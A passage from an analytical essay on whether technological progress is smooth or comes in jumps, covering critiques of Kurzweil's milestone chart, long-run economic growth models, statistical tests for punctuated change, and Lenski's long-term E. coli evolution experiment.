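people before someone loses it, counting the first. That is 10 people at 90 percent accuracy, 20 at 95 percent and 100 at 99 percent. Steady gains in copying would then bring accelerating gains in culture, even if evolution had selected for culture from the start. Population could have a similar effect. In one model that Duran-Nebreda and colleagues describe, knowledge begins to accumulate only above a certain number of learners, with no change in the brain. Neither argument guarantees a jump in the total, though. Catching a fish is easier to copy than building a house, so different skills would become sustainable at different times.

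His other doubt is that researchers also overlook things. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them. While an idea is neglected, a smooth fall in the price of the resources it needs can make the eventual jump larger. At Nordhaus's average log gain of 0.45 a year, the computation available per dollar would grow by a factor of $e^{4.5}$, or about 90, over ten years of neglect. If the idea could use all of it, someone who finally tried it might see most of a decade's progress at once.

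Alexander ended up giving the human case little weight as evidence, which seems right. It is one event, and people discuss it because it is the most dramatic of its kind in 500 million years. It shows that a very large jump is possible on a measure that matters to us, but not how often such jumps happen or whether they happen on measures that selection has favored throughout.

### Where the comparison fails

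Foresight is the most obvious difference between technology and evolution. A population can get stuck on a local peak, a design that every small change makes worse. Engineers can choose to build something worse, such as a slow and expensive prototype, because they expect to improve it. This shortens the periods of little progress between jumps. But foresight also allows larger jumps. An engineer with a good theory can redesign half a machine and have it work, while a mutation that redesigned half an animal would almost certainly kill it. So foresight makes progress smoother mainly when people use it to schedule successors to current technologies, as chipmakers did.

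Features also move between technologies much more freely than genes move between species, though some genes do. Cornets mostly descend from earlier models, but Duran-Nebreda and colleagues report far more copying between branches of the cornet family tree than in many biological systems. This borrowing gives each technology many more sources of improvement, which should make its progress steadier. When a design stalls, its makers can take a part from a successful one instead of inventing their own.

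Borrowing components can make aggregate progress less smooth. When many technologies depend on the same component, they improve or stall with it, so adding more technologies steadies the total only up to a point. Evolution probably has less of this problem, because a useful gene in beetles rarely helps whales, but it is more exposed than technology to climate shocks that affect many species at once.

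Progress on a measure tends to be smoother when people deliberately try to improve it, for the reason Christiano gave. This effect is weaker when the goal is all-or-nothing. Yudkowsky's example is the Wright brothers, who built the first airplane that could fly at all rather than improving on one that almost flew. Their wings and engines may still have improved gradually.

Selection pressures also change less for some technologies than they do in nature. A species faces new climates, predators and competitors, and a trait that helped its ancestors may become harmful. Buyers, by contrast, have always wanted cheaper computing. Such steady pressure favors a smooth curve, and most traits in most species have not faced pressure nearly as steady over a comparable number of generations. But if customers suddenly care about a property that engineers had ignored, such as energy use, the easy improvements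 may all come at once, as Christiano thinks they did in human evolution.

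## The view that the smooth long-run curve comes from how it is drawn

The four views so far disagree about how technology advances. A fifth view is that the way a graph is drawn can turn a very uneven history into a smooth line. It applies mainly to curves that cover thousands or billions of years, for which somebody has to decide which events to plot, what to measure and how to fill in missing data.

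### Kurzweil's milestone chart

The best-known example is a chart in Kurzweil (2005), *The Singularity Is Near*, of about twenty key events over almost four billion years, from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next event on the list. The next event after the origin of life came two billion years later, while the World Wide Web came 14 years after the personal computer. Both scales are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line. Kurzweil takes this as evidence of a continuous acceleration that began in biology and carried on into technology. He uses his gas analogy to explain how accidents might average out, and offers the chart as evidence that they have done so since life began.

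Most of the dates are credible. *Chart Countdown to Singularity* lists Kurzweil's sources for them, and many are research papers on fossils, early humans and archaeology. The problems come from the axes and the choice of events.

### What the axes force

Let $A_i$ be the age of an event and $A_{i+1}$ the age of the next event on the list. The gap between them is

$$G_i=A_i-A_{i+1}\le A_i,$$

because the next event has already happened. A gap can never exceed the age of the event that opens it, so an invention from 100 years ago cannot have a 1,000-year gap after it. Every point must lie on or below the diagonal, and recent events must have short gaps.

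The axes do not force the points onto a line. If the events came every 100 million years, they would form a flat row. To get a line of slope one, the gaps have to shrink in proportion to age, which could happen because history sped up or because people list fewer events from the distant past. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), a blog post, works out the second case. Suppose a list-maker spreads events evenly along a timeline marked 10, 100 and 1,000 years ago, and so on. Each event is then a fixed fraction $q$ of the age of the one before, and

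$$G_i=(1-q)A_i, \qquad \log G_i=\log A_i+\log(1-q).$$

This is a line of slope one for any value of $q$.

For example, a hypothetical society has made exactly one important invention every ten years for 10,000 years. A historian picks seven of them, the most recent from ten years ago.

| Age of invention (years) | Years to the next one listed | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7,000 | 70% |
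| 3,000 | 2,000 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
| 300 | 200 | 67% |
| 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 30 | 20 | 67% |

These points lie almost exactly along a line of slope one on Kurzweil's axes. Invention seems to have become 350 times faster, even though its pace was constant.

The historian doesn't need to space the events so neatly. Suppose instead that the chance of listing an invention is $10/A$, so that the list includes about one in ten of the inventions from a century ago and one in a thousand of those from 10,000 years ago. Each gap is then equally likely to be any fraction of the age, from almost nothing to almost all of it. That is a lot of scatter, but a chart like Kurzweil's covers about eight powers of ten and hides most of it. Over that range, the logarithm of age has a variance of about 5.33, and the scatter adds only 0.19, so a straight line would account for about

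$$\frac{5.33}{5.33+0.19}\approx 97\%$$

of the variation in the log gaps. The list would contain about 18 events, close to the number on Kurzweil's chart. *A Cute Gimmick* (2006), another blog post, makes a similar point about how forgiving these scales are, since doubling or halving a date barely moves its point.

None of this shows that the pace of change was constant. *A Cute Gimmick* accepts that human technology changes faster than natural selection. The blog that published *Special Present fallacy* had also suggested that population growth could explain the acceleration of the last two thousand years, if every billion people produce two breakthroughs per century. At that rate, a world of 250 million people would produce one breakthrough every 200 years, and a world of 6.5 billion about one every eight years. But a biased list of steady progress can give the same line as an unbiased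 list of accelerating progress, so we cannot tell from the line which we have.

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber noted that the intervals between the most notable events in the last $2^9$ human lifetimes, or about 40,000 years, seemed to shrink exponentially toward zero. Although he found this acceleration striking, he asked whether it was only a by-product of how people allocate memory to the past.

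### Whether more lists help

Kurzweil (2006) answers the charge that he picked his milestones selectively by saying that other people's lists give the same line, and that most of their compilers did not even discuss acceleration. The lists came from Modis, who had faced the same criticism. He first used 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues, and critics said the choice could be biased. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, therefore combined 302 dates from 13 lists, including Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar and timelines from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History.

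Using other people's lists weakens the suspicion that Kurzweil picked points to fit a line, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the list-makers share. They were all writing for modern readers, who know and care more about recent events. The lists are also not fully independent. Modis (2006) complains in *The Singularity Myth* that Kurzweil counted 15 independent sources when one of them was an average of 13 others. One list consisted of Modis's own guesses, and another came to him without dates, which he added himself.

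Sagan's list is the only one that both covers the whole period and came with dates, and its calendar format created much of its pattern. Sagan compressed 15 billion years into one calendar year, so a day represents about 41 million years and a second about 475 years. In the version that Modis prints, 14 consecutive gaps between 620 million and 41 million years ago are all 38 to 50 million years long, or about a day each. The last ten gaps, covering 4,800 years, are all 400 or 500 years long, or about a second each. Modis noticed this and suspected that the calendar was driving the choice of events. Events don't accelerate within either stretch, and the gaps get shorter mainly because Sagan switched to smaller units of time.

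In the Britannica list, by contrast, the acceleration comes from the last three entries: an ice age 2.4 million years ago, modern humans 100,000 years ago, and the present. From 420 million to 66 million years ago, the events come 10 to 74 million years apart, with no tendency to speed up. On these axes, a gap can be no longer than the time from its first event to the present, and the gaps before the last three entries are all at least 95 percent of that maximum. If the list stopped at the extinction of the dinosaurs, it would show little acceleration after plants colonized land.

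To combine the lists, Modis sorted the dates into time bins that get wider toward the past on a logarithmic scale, and chose their widths so that each bin would catch one cluster. He used the peaks in the binned dates to define 28 "canonical" milestones. Bins like these push the milestones toward even spacing on a logarithmic timeline, which produces the line. Even so, Modis found that the pace of the milestones accelerates in about seven steps, separated by periods of roughly regular spacing, one of which lasted almost 800 million years.

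Modis later repeated the exercise for human history alone in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates, but most of the 128 milestones came from Sagan's list, two other lists from the original study, and a new list by ChatGPT. Four scientists suggested one or two additions each after seeing the list of milestones. The new study does little to remove a shared bias, since ChatGPT presumably learned from many of the same timelines.

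Biologists also object to the choice of lineage. Kurzweil's chart includes reptiles, mammals, primates, apes and humans. It follows one surviving lineage, so it cannot show the pace of evolution as a whole. The biologist PZ Myers, whom *Is the Singularity Near?* (2011) quotes, points out that cows have a similar series of ancestors, and asks whether they were on course for the same future. A list for cows could go from mammals to hoofed mammals, ruminants, the cattle family and domestic cattle. The time between groups would also tend to shrink, because each group is a branch of the one before and the list ends in the present. World of Weird Things' *ray kurzweil’s exponential mythology* adds that the chart leaves out evolutionary dead ends and mass extinctions, and that its technologies include the personal computer but not spaceflight.

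### Extending the line to the present

The blogger Kevin Drum noticed that Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before Kurzweil's book came out. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he extended the line to the month before he wrote and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied that nobody can validly extend a line on a chart with two logarithmic axes, and that the chart shows only that change accelerated in the past.

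Kurzweil is right that a logarithmic scale of years before the present cannot show the future, but Drum had extended the line only through years that had already passed. If events were as dense there as on the rest of the chart, the period from 30 years ago to one month ago should contain six or seven more, but Kurzweil's list has only the web. His reply also weakens his own case, because a chart that shows only past acceleration cannot support a forecast, and he had titled it "Countdown to Singularity".

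In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly made the broader criticism that the chart would have shown the singularity arriving in the present whenever someone drew it. A chart drawn in 1800, for example, would have shown it arriving in 1800. Moving the present back two centuries hardly changes the age of anything before the invention of writing, so most of the line stays where it is. Someone listing milestones in 1800 would have filled in the rest with events that were recent then.

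*A Cute Gimmick* makes the same kind of chart for 1906, when the printing press was 450 years old, the steam engine 200, the railroad 100, the telegraph 70, the telephone 30 and radio 12. Each gap between inventions is 30 to 60 percent of the older invention's age, so invention also appears to accelerate toward 1906. If the line measured an approach to some real date, charts from 1806, 1906 and 2006 should agree on that date. *A Cute Gimmick* also notes that Kurzweil plots the telephone, electricity and radio as a single event. Counting them separately would spoil the line, and one could then argue that major inventions have come every 15 to 20 years since the industrial revolution.

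Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He agreed with Kelly that exponential growth looks the same everywhere, but argued that its effects still differ. When a computer network grew from 10,000 machines to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared, but growth from 10 million to 20 million changed society. This is a reasonable defense of exponential growth in networks, but not of the milestone chart. Kurzweil's better suggestion is to plot how long each communication technology took to reach mass use against ordinary calendar time. That removes the special role of the present, although someone still has to choose the technologies.

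Modis did turn his milestones into forecasts, but neither of the two described here is much of a test, because people decide afterward what counts as a milestone. He assumed that all the milestones were equally important and defined importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one. By this definition, complexity rises faster whenever milestones get closer together, so it is not measured separately from their timing. An exponential fit implied further milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018. According to Modis, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, his update about twenty years later, none appeared. But a defender of the exponential could nominate the smartphone in 2007, the Go-playing program AlphaGo in 2016 and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Modis's preferred S-curve put the next milestone in the 2030s,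 and he has since decided that it was AI, in 2023.

### World output over thousands of years

Estimates of world output avoid the problem of choosing events, because economists defined output for other reasons. Yet people have drawn very different curves through similar data. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson described human history as a few periods of steady exponential growth. In his account, output doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, about every 900 years under farming, and about every 15 years under modern industry. Growth is smooth within each period, but the growth rate changes abruptly between periods, and another change could follow.

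In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman instead fitted a single random process that resembles the earlier equation $dy/dt=c\,y^{\varphi}$, with $\varphi$ above 1 and random shocks added. Larger economies produce more ideas, which make them grow faster. Without the shocks, each doubling takes $2^{-(\varphi-1)}$ times as long as the one before. If $\varphi$ is 1.5, that is 71 percent as long, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 3.4 times the length of the first. The model's median date for infinite output was 2047, which Roodman treated as a sign that something must change, not as a literal prediction. Compared with the model's predictions, growth was surprisingly fast in the nineteenth century and has been surprisingly slow recently.

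In this equation, the time until the next doubling is always the same fraction of the time left before output becomes infinite. If output becomes infinite at a date near the present, the doublings fall on a line just like Kurzweil's. But this pattern would be real if the measurements were good.

Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, objected that estimates from before about 1500 are largely guesses, so we cannot tell from them whether growth accelerated continuously or in a few steps. Long-run output series rely heavily on population estimates, and published figures for world population range from about 1 to 10 million in 10,000 BCE and from about 170 to 400 million in the year 1.

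| 10,000 BCE | Year 1 | Yearly growth before year 1 | Yearly growth from year 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 170 million | 0.028% | 0.065% |
| 1 million | 400 million | 0.060% | 0.008% |

With one choice growth more than doubles, and with the other it falls by almost nine-tenths. Data since 1500 are better and show a large acceleration, but a single transition to industrial growth could explain it just as well as a process that has been accelerating for 12,000 years. Garfinkel's objection therefore means that the early part of Hanson's or Roodman's curve adds very little evidence, though it does not show that either of them is wrong.

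### Choosing a measure that rises smoothly

Even with good data, people can make a history look continuous by choosing the measure afterward. If one measure in twenty would look smooth by chance, someone who tries 50 unrelated measures has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one that does. Combining measures gives even more freedom, because one property can rise while another falls.

Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, did this openly for infantry weapons. They collected data on more than 120 weapons, from medieval bows to assault rifles, and found no obvious trend in the energy of the projectile. Range and rate of fire were irregular too. They therefore looked for a combination that would follow a regular path, and reported one that had done so for 800 years:

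$$F\propto V^{2.0}D^{2.35}M^{0.61}R^{0.39},$$

where $V$ is the speed of the projectile, $D$ the effective range, $M$ the projectile's mass and $R$ the rate of fire. Kott and colleagues fitted the exponents and the curve over time together, so they chose the weights partly because the result was smooth. They tried five curves, including a plain exponential, several that accelerate, and one with a break in 1832. All five fitted well, accounting for 94 to 96 percent of the variation, but each needed a different definition of $F$. The exponent on rate of fire ranged from 0.02 to 0.92.

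An early handgun from 1350 shows how much the weights matter. Its projectile was three times as fast as that of a longbow from 1180, but the gun had a third of the range and fired a tenth as often. It was a large advance if judged by speed alone, but about six times worse than the longbow by the fitted formula.

Kott and colleagues tested the trend by fitting it to weapons from before 1800 or 1900 and predicting later ones. The average error was about 11 percent for the formula above. This seems to be the error in the logarithm of $F$, in which case a typical prediction for a modern rifle would be off by a factor of almost five. The test is the best evidence that the trend is more than a product of the fitting, but Kott and colleagues also used its errors to help choose among the five curves. They leave open whether $F$ measures performance at all, and warn that raising it will not necessarily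 make a better weapon. New weapons can provide a fairer test of the law, because the exponents are already published. The law implies that by 2050 $F$ should be about six times as high as for the best weapon in their data.

### Measures fixed in advance

This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Moore's original forecast, because he published both the measure and the prediction in advance and could not adjust either to fit what happened next. It applies more to later versions of Moore's law, because people kept revising them.

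It is also hard to make prices per unit of a standard product look smooth by choosing a convenient measure. Buyers paid for memory by the bit and for solar panels by the watt for practical reasons, so nobody had to invent a formula to make those prices fall smoothly. Similarly, the rules of pole vaulting fix how height is measured before anyone jumps. A fixed measure can still give an irregular curve, and memory prices do fluctuate from year to year. Cost datasets may also leave out technologies that failed to improve.

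How the curve is drawn explains less of the trend in computing since 1945. Nordhaus had to choose which calculations to compare and how to link old machines to new ones, and those choices affect the measured rate. But buyers wanted cheaper calculation throughout, and the price falls in every index he compared. The objections to the milestone chart therefore mostly don't apply to the price of computing, though they do remove the main reason to treat its fall as the latest part of a smooth curve that began with the origin of life.

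## Tests that separate smooth change from punctuated change

If people choose a measure in advance, they can test statistically whether it rises smoothly. Two hypothetical technologies show how the tests work. Process A has a yearly log gain that is normally distributed, with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Process B has a 10 percent chance each year of a log gain of 1.0, which makes it about 2.7 times better, and otherwise does not change. In both, each year's gain is independent of the others.

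Both processes average 0.10 a year, or 3.0 over 30 years, which is a 20-fold improvement. The variances of independent gains add, so the standard deviation of the 30-year total is $\sqrt{30}$ times that of a single year. A rerun of A would typically end within about 12 percent of the 20-fold improvement. A rerun of B would typically differ from it by a factor of about five, and 4 percent of reruns would show no improvement.

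| | Process A | Process B |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly gain | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation of yearly gains | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Excess kurtosis of yearly gains | 0 | 5.1 |
| Share of 30-year gain from the three best years | 13% | 100%, if there are three jumps |
| Standard deviation of the 30-year total | 0.11 | 1.64 |
| Typical error of a ten-year forecast | 0.07 | 1.10 |

### Yearly gains and the largest steps

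A large spread in yearly gains does not prove that a technology jumps. Normally distributed gains with B's mean and standard deviation would be just as variable, but performance would rise in 63 percent of years and fall in 37 percent. Excess kurtosis can tell the two apart, because it depends on how much of the variation comes from rare, extreme values. For a yearly gain $g$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

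$$\frac{E[(g-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}-3,$$

which is 0 for a normal distribution. For a process that jumps by a fixed amount with probability $p$ and otherwise stays put, it equals $1/[p(1-p)]-6$, or 5.1 when $p$ is 0.1.

This number is unreliable in short series. Thirty years of B contain three jumps on average, which give a value of 5.1. A single jump would give 25, and six would give only 0.25, close to the value for a normal distribution. The number also depends more on how rare the jumps are than on how large they are, and a technology that jumped in half of all years would score −2.

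The share of the total gain that comes from the largest steps is easier to interpret. In A, the three best years out of 30 typically supply 13 percent of the gain, little more than the 10 percent they would supply if growth were even. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) applies two versions of this test to electronic components. It counts a year as an advance if performance rises by more than about 26 percent, then measures how long runs of consecutive advances last and how much of the gain over three years comes in the first. No year in A would count as an advance. In B, 90 percent of the runs would last a single year, and the first year would supply an average of 90 percent of the three-year gain.

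Starting every window with an advance makes progress look more concentrated than it is. Suppose that yearly gains are normally distributed with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The years that pass the threshold have an average gain of 0.31, while the two years after them still average 0.10 each. The first year then accounts for about 60 percent of the three-year gain, compared with a third if the windows started in randomly chosen years.

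Tracking a frontier can add to this bias. M'Hamdi and Jeong calculate the 99th percentile of products released each year and use the best value reached so far. If a measurement error put A's performance 0.30 too high in one year, its frontier would appear to jump by 0.40 and then stay flat for about three years.

### Waiting times

The waiting times between jumps show whether the jumps are related. B's jumps come 10 years apart on average, and after 20 years without one, the expected further wait is still 10 years. A test for the clustering that Yin and Wang found in their nine fields would therefore find no clustering in B, even though all of B's progress comes in jumps.

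Yin and Wang also look at the time since the last record as a share of the whole history. In B that time averages about 10 years, so its share falls from a tenth after a century to a hundredth after a millennium. If waiting times have a heavy enough tail, the share stays roughly constant as the history gets longer. The spread in the number of jumps is another clue. In B it falls from 55 percent of the mean after 30 years to 17 percent after 300, but it can stay large if jumps set off other jumps.

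Differences between technologies can look like clustering. Suppose half of a group of technologies have a 15 percent chance of jumping each year and the other half have a 5 percent chance. If a technology has just jumped, the expected wait for its next jump is 10 years. If it then goes 20 years without a jump, the expected wait from that point is about 17 years, because it is probably one of the slow ones. The waits are correlated even though no jump affected any other.

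The unit of time also matters, since Yin and Wang count attempts rather than years. If records come at the 10th, 100th and 1,000th attempts, the second gap between records is ten times as long as the first, measured in attempts. But if the total number of attempts grows tenfold every decade, those records arrive exactly ten years apart.

### A fixed line or a random walk

A technology can depart from its trend in two ways. If $y_t$ is the logarithm of performance and $\mu$ is the average yearly gain, then either

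$$y_t=y_0+\mu t+e_t \qquad\text{or}\qquad y_t=y_{t-1}+\mu+n_t.$$

The first equation describes noise around a fixed line, where each error $e_t$ affects only one year. The second is a random walk with drift, in which each shock $n_t$ permanently changes the level from which later growth starts. A and B are both random walks with drift.

The two can look alike from one year to the next. If performance varies around a fixed line by 0.014, its yearly gains vary by 0.02, like A's. But its total gain over 30 years also varies by only 0.02, compared with 0.11 for A. Variation around a fixed line is the earlier steering model with $k=1$, so successive gains have a correlation of −0.5.

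Standard tests for telling the two apart are weak on short records, so Farmer and Lafond compared forecasts instead. They used hindcasts, which are forecasts made with only the data available at some past date. For a random walk with yearly standard deviation $K$, a forecast $\tau$ years ahead based on the last $m$ yearly gains has an expected squared error of

$$K^2\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

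The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and the second comes from error in estimating the drift. That estimate depends only on the first and last values in the sample, so the points in between don't improve it. With 30 years of data, the standard error of the drift is 0.004 for A and 0.055 for B, which is more than half of B's true rate.

With the same 30 years of data, forecasts for A are typically off by 0.02 after one year and 0.07 after ten, while forecasts for B are off by 0.30 and 1.10. The errors grow in the same proportion, so their growth with the horizon cannot separate smooth change from punctuated change. It does show whether shocks accumulate, because errors around a fixed line would hardly grow. If good years tended to follow good years over long periods, the squared error would grow faster than $\tau$. This can be hard to detect because the second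 term already grows as $\tau^2$, and when forecasts use only five yearly gains, it supplies 80 percent of the expected squared error at 20 years.

The size of individual errors in hindcasts can still reveal jumps. Farmer and Lafond divide each error by the noise in the data used for the forecast, usually the last five yearly gains. B has no jump in 59 percent of five-year periods. If its gains also contained ordinary noise of 0.02 a year, a jump after such a period would be about 50 times the estimated noise. A few errors that large would stand out among thousands of forecasts. But the forecasts overlap, so they provide far fewer independent tests. To account for this, Farmer and Lafond simulate datasets of the same size and make the same forecasts on them, which shows how much the results vary by chance.

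### Correlation created by yearly averages

Many cost records list yearly averages instead of values on a fixed date, which can make one jump look like two smaller gains in a row. If B's log performance jumps by 1.0 on July 1, its yearly average rises by 0.5 that year and by another 0.5 the next.

The economist Holbrook Working described this effect in 1960. For a random walk that moves throughout the year, averaging gives successive yearly gains a correlation of about 0.25, even if the shocks are independent. Averaging also reduces the spread of the gains by nearly a fifth. Farmer and Lafond mention averaging as one possible source of the positive correlation in their data. But their forecast errors imply a correlation of about 0.45, so averaging can explain only part of the correlation.

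Averaging could also hide the signs of planning. In the steering model with $k = 1/2$, taking yearly averages would weaken the correlation between successive gains from −0.25 to about −0.04, too weak to distinguish from zero in a few decades of data.

### Hunt's comparison of models

Paleontologists have long disagreed about how to read the same fossils. A series of trilobites called *Flexicalymene* has served as an example of both pulsed and gradual change. Gene Hunt, a paleontologist at the Smithsonian Institution, replaced such verbal judgments with competing statistical models. In *Fitting and comparing models of phyletic evolution* (2006), Hunt treats a lineage as a series of steps whose mean gives its direction and whose variance gives its volatility. As *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data* writes it out, the change between two samples $T$ steps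 apart then has a normal distribution with

$$\text{mean}=T\mu, \qquad \text{variance}=T\sigma^2+\frac{V_1}{n_1}+\frac{V_2}{n_2},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the steps. The last two terms are sampling error, which depends on the variation among individuals, $V$, and the number of specimens, $n$, in each sample.

The directional-change model allows $\mu$ to take any value, while the random-walk model sets it to zero. Under stasis, the trait varies around a constant level and changes do not accumulate. *Gradual or pulsed evolution* (Hunt, 2008) models punctuation by dividing the series into segments and fitting a separate model to each. In the simplest version, the trait has one level before a jump and another after it.

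The likelihood $L$ is the probability density that a model assigns to the observed data. A model with more parameters can usually fit better even when the extra ones mean nothing, so Hunt compares the models by

$$\text{AIC}=-2\ln L+2K,$$

where $K$ is now the number of parameters and a lower score is better. (In practice Hunt uses a version with a correction for short series.) A model's relative support is proportional to $e^{-\Delta/2}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between its score and the best one. For the trilobites, Hunt's *Evolutionary Patterns in Fossil Lineages* reports a score of 7.42 for a single punctuation and 8.01 for a random walk, which gives them 51 and 38 percent of the support. The punctuated model leads, but a random walk remains quite plausible.

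Directional change would easily win on A. The result for B depends on which models are compared. Suppose B jumps three times in 30 years at even intervals, and its measured level varies by 0.02 between jumps. A model with four levels and three jumps would beat directional change by more than 100 points, despite having eight parameters instead of two. But if the only punctuated model allowed just one jump, directional change would win, a random walk would come a close second, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that B was not punctuated.

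Even a well-chosen set of models may not show how a change happened. *Trait Evolution*, a teaching page on Hunt's software, gives an example that fits nine models to 21 samples. A single jump gets 42 percent of the support, and a random walk that later turns into stasis gets 47 percent. Sampling error makes the problem worse, and it accounts for an average of 44 percent of the variation in the fossil series that Hunt compiled.

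B also differs from Hunt's punctuated models, in which the rules of change shift over time. B follows the same rule every year but has rare, large steps. *Inferring ancestral states without assuming neutrality or gradualism using a stable model* (2014) also uses a fixed rule. It draws steps from a heavy-tailed distribution that includes ordinary random motion as a special case, so one unchanging process can produce both quiet periods and bursts. From a record with two or three jumps, we could rarely tell such a process from a change in the rules.

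### Short series and aggregates

None of these tests can detect a jump that has not happened yet. The chance that B has no jump in 15 years is $0.9^{15}$, or about 21 percent, and it falls below 5 percent only after 29 years. Many of the cost records that Farmer and Lafond used have only 15 or 20 points. Pooling records helps if the technologies behave alike, since 50 independent copies of B would have about 75 jumps in total over 15 years.

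The way technologies are selected for a dataset can undo much of this benefit. Farmer and Lafond wanted to study technologies that improve, so they dropped those whose average gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. With 15 yearly gains, their rule would drop every copy of B that had fewer than two jumps, which is 55 percent of the copies. Any dataset chosen this way may contain too few technologies that improve in rare jumps.

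Aggregation is a more fundamental limit. The average log performance of 1,000 independent copies of B has a yearly standard deviation of $0.30/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.0095. This is less than half of A's, although every copy advances only in jumps. About 225 copies would be enough to match A. The excess kurtosis of the average is 0.005, and no year contributes much more than any other. An aggregate curve therefore cannot reveal the process beneath it, and only data on the separate technologies can. (Even a correlation of 0.01 between the copies would make their average less steady than A.)

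Measuring over longer intervals also smooths B, but slowly. B's total gain over 225 years varies as much, relative to its mean, as A's gain in a single year.

So the five views are easiest to tell apart using long records of individual technologies, based on measures chosen in advance. The table shows what each view predicts.

| View | Spread and kurtosis of yearly gains | Share from the largest steps | Waiting times | Forecast error |
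|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents average out | Low in aggregates, possibly high in single technologies | Small in aggregates | No clustering | Squared error grows in proportion to the horizon |
| Blind search | High if records are rare, low if they are frequent and small | Large if records are rare | No clustering within a technology | Grows, then levels off if the number of draws stays on its path |
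| Effort and planning | Low, with weak years after strong ones | Small | More regular than chance | Levels off while effort and targets stay on course |
| Progress comes in jumps | High, even in aggregates if jumps are linked | Large | Clustered if jumps set off other jumps | Large, and grows faster than a random walk's if jumps cluster |
| The curve comes from how it is drawn | Low on the chosen measure, higher on measures fixed in advance | Small on the chosen measure, larger on others | Acceleration disappears when a fixed rule selects the events | Small on the data used to draw the curve, large on new data |

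## What fossils and laboratory evolution show

Biology has one experiment that comes close to the kind of record these tests need. According to *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain in 1988, and they have evolved separately ever since. Every day a researcher moves 1 percent of each culture into fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply for about 6.6 generations until the sugar runs out. The laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations, and the frozen bacteria stay alive, so bacteria from different periods can compete directly.

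Fitness in this experiment means the ratio of two strains' growth rates when they share a flask, so it does not measure how productive a strain is on its own. *The stagnation paradox* points out that the evolved populations, grown separately, yield fewer cells than their ancestor.

### Steps up close and a curve from a distance

In 1996 Santiago Elena, Vaughn Cooper and Lenski reported that the average cell size in one population had grown in sudden steps over 3,000 generations. According to Scientific American, they explained that mutations that greatly improved fitness were rare among the millions that occurred. When one appeared, it swept through the population and cell size surged, then changed little until the next one. Critics replied that the steps came from sampling too often, and that less frequent samples would have shown gradual growth.

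The spread of a single mutation can look smooth or abrupt, depending on how often the population is sampled. Stanek, Cooper and Lenski (*Identification and dynamics of a beneficial mutation in a long-term evolution experiment*, 2009) traced part of one population's improvement to the insertion of a single DNA letter, which raises fitness by about 5 percent. With that advantage, a mutation needs about 130 generations, or 19 days, to go from 10 to 90 percent of the population. Daily samples would show a smooth S-curve, while samples 500 generations apart would show a jump. On a graph of 50,000 generations, the step would be hard to find among all the others.

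On that longest scale the curve is smooth, but it isn't exponential. Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted the average fitness of the populations over 50,000 generations in 2013. Their equation, as Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give it, is

$$w=(1+0.00515\,t)^{0.0950},$$

where $w$ is fitness relative to the ancestor and $t$ is the number of generations. The table shows what this implies.

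| Generation | Fitness | Average log gain per 1,000 generations since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | |
| 2,000 | 1.26 | 0.115 |
| 10,000 | 1.46 | 0.018 |
| 20,000 | 1.55 | 0.006 |
| 40,000 | 1.66 | 0.003 |
| 60,000 | 1.72 | 0.002 |

The first 2,000 generations account for 42 percent of the gain in log fitness over 60,000 generations. If the bacteria had kept up that early pace, they would have been about 1,000 times as fit as their ancestor by generation 60,000. Instead, the equation predicts that they would reach twice the ancestor's fitness after about 290,000 generations, or 120 years, and four times its fitness about 175,000 years after that.

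Wiser and colleagues also tried a curve with a ceiling, at 1.70 times the ancestor's fitness, but it fitted the data less well than the power law. When they fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted later fitness accurately, while the curve with a ceiling underestimated it. Lenski and colleagues then ran more than 1,100 new competitions with nine of the populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, fitness rose by 5.1 percent, compared with predictions of 3.9 percent from the power law and 1.3 percent from the curve with a ceiling. The bacteria showed no sign of running out of improvements, even in an environment that never changes.

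This is roughly what the search models predict for constant effort. The populations are about the same size every day, so the number of new mutations each year hardly changes, except in a few populations whose mutation rates rose. In Kortum's model, a constant number of draws each year, here mutations, makes the frontier grow as $t^{1/b}$, and an exponent of 0.095 corresponds to a $b$ of 10.5. For fitness to grow exponentially at 1 percent a year, the number of new mutations per year would have to grow by about 10.5 percent a year. Blind search alone has produced smooth growth here, but the percentage growth rate has fallen over time.

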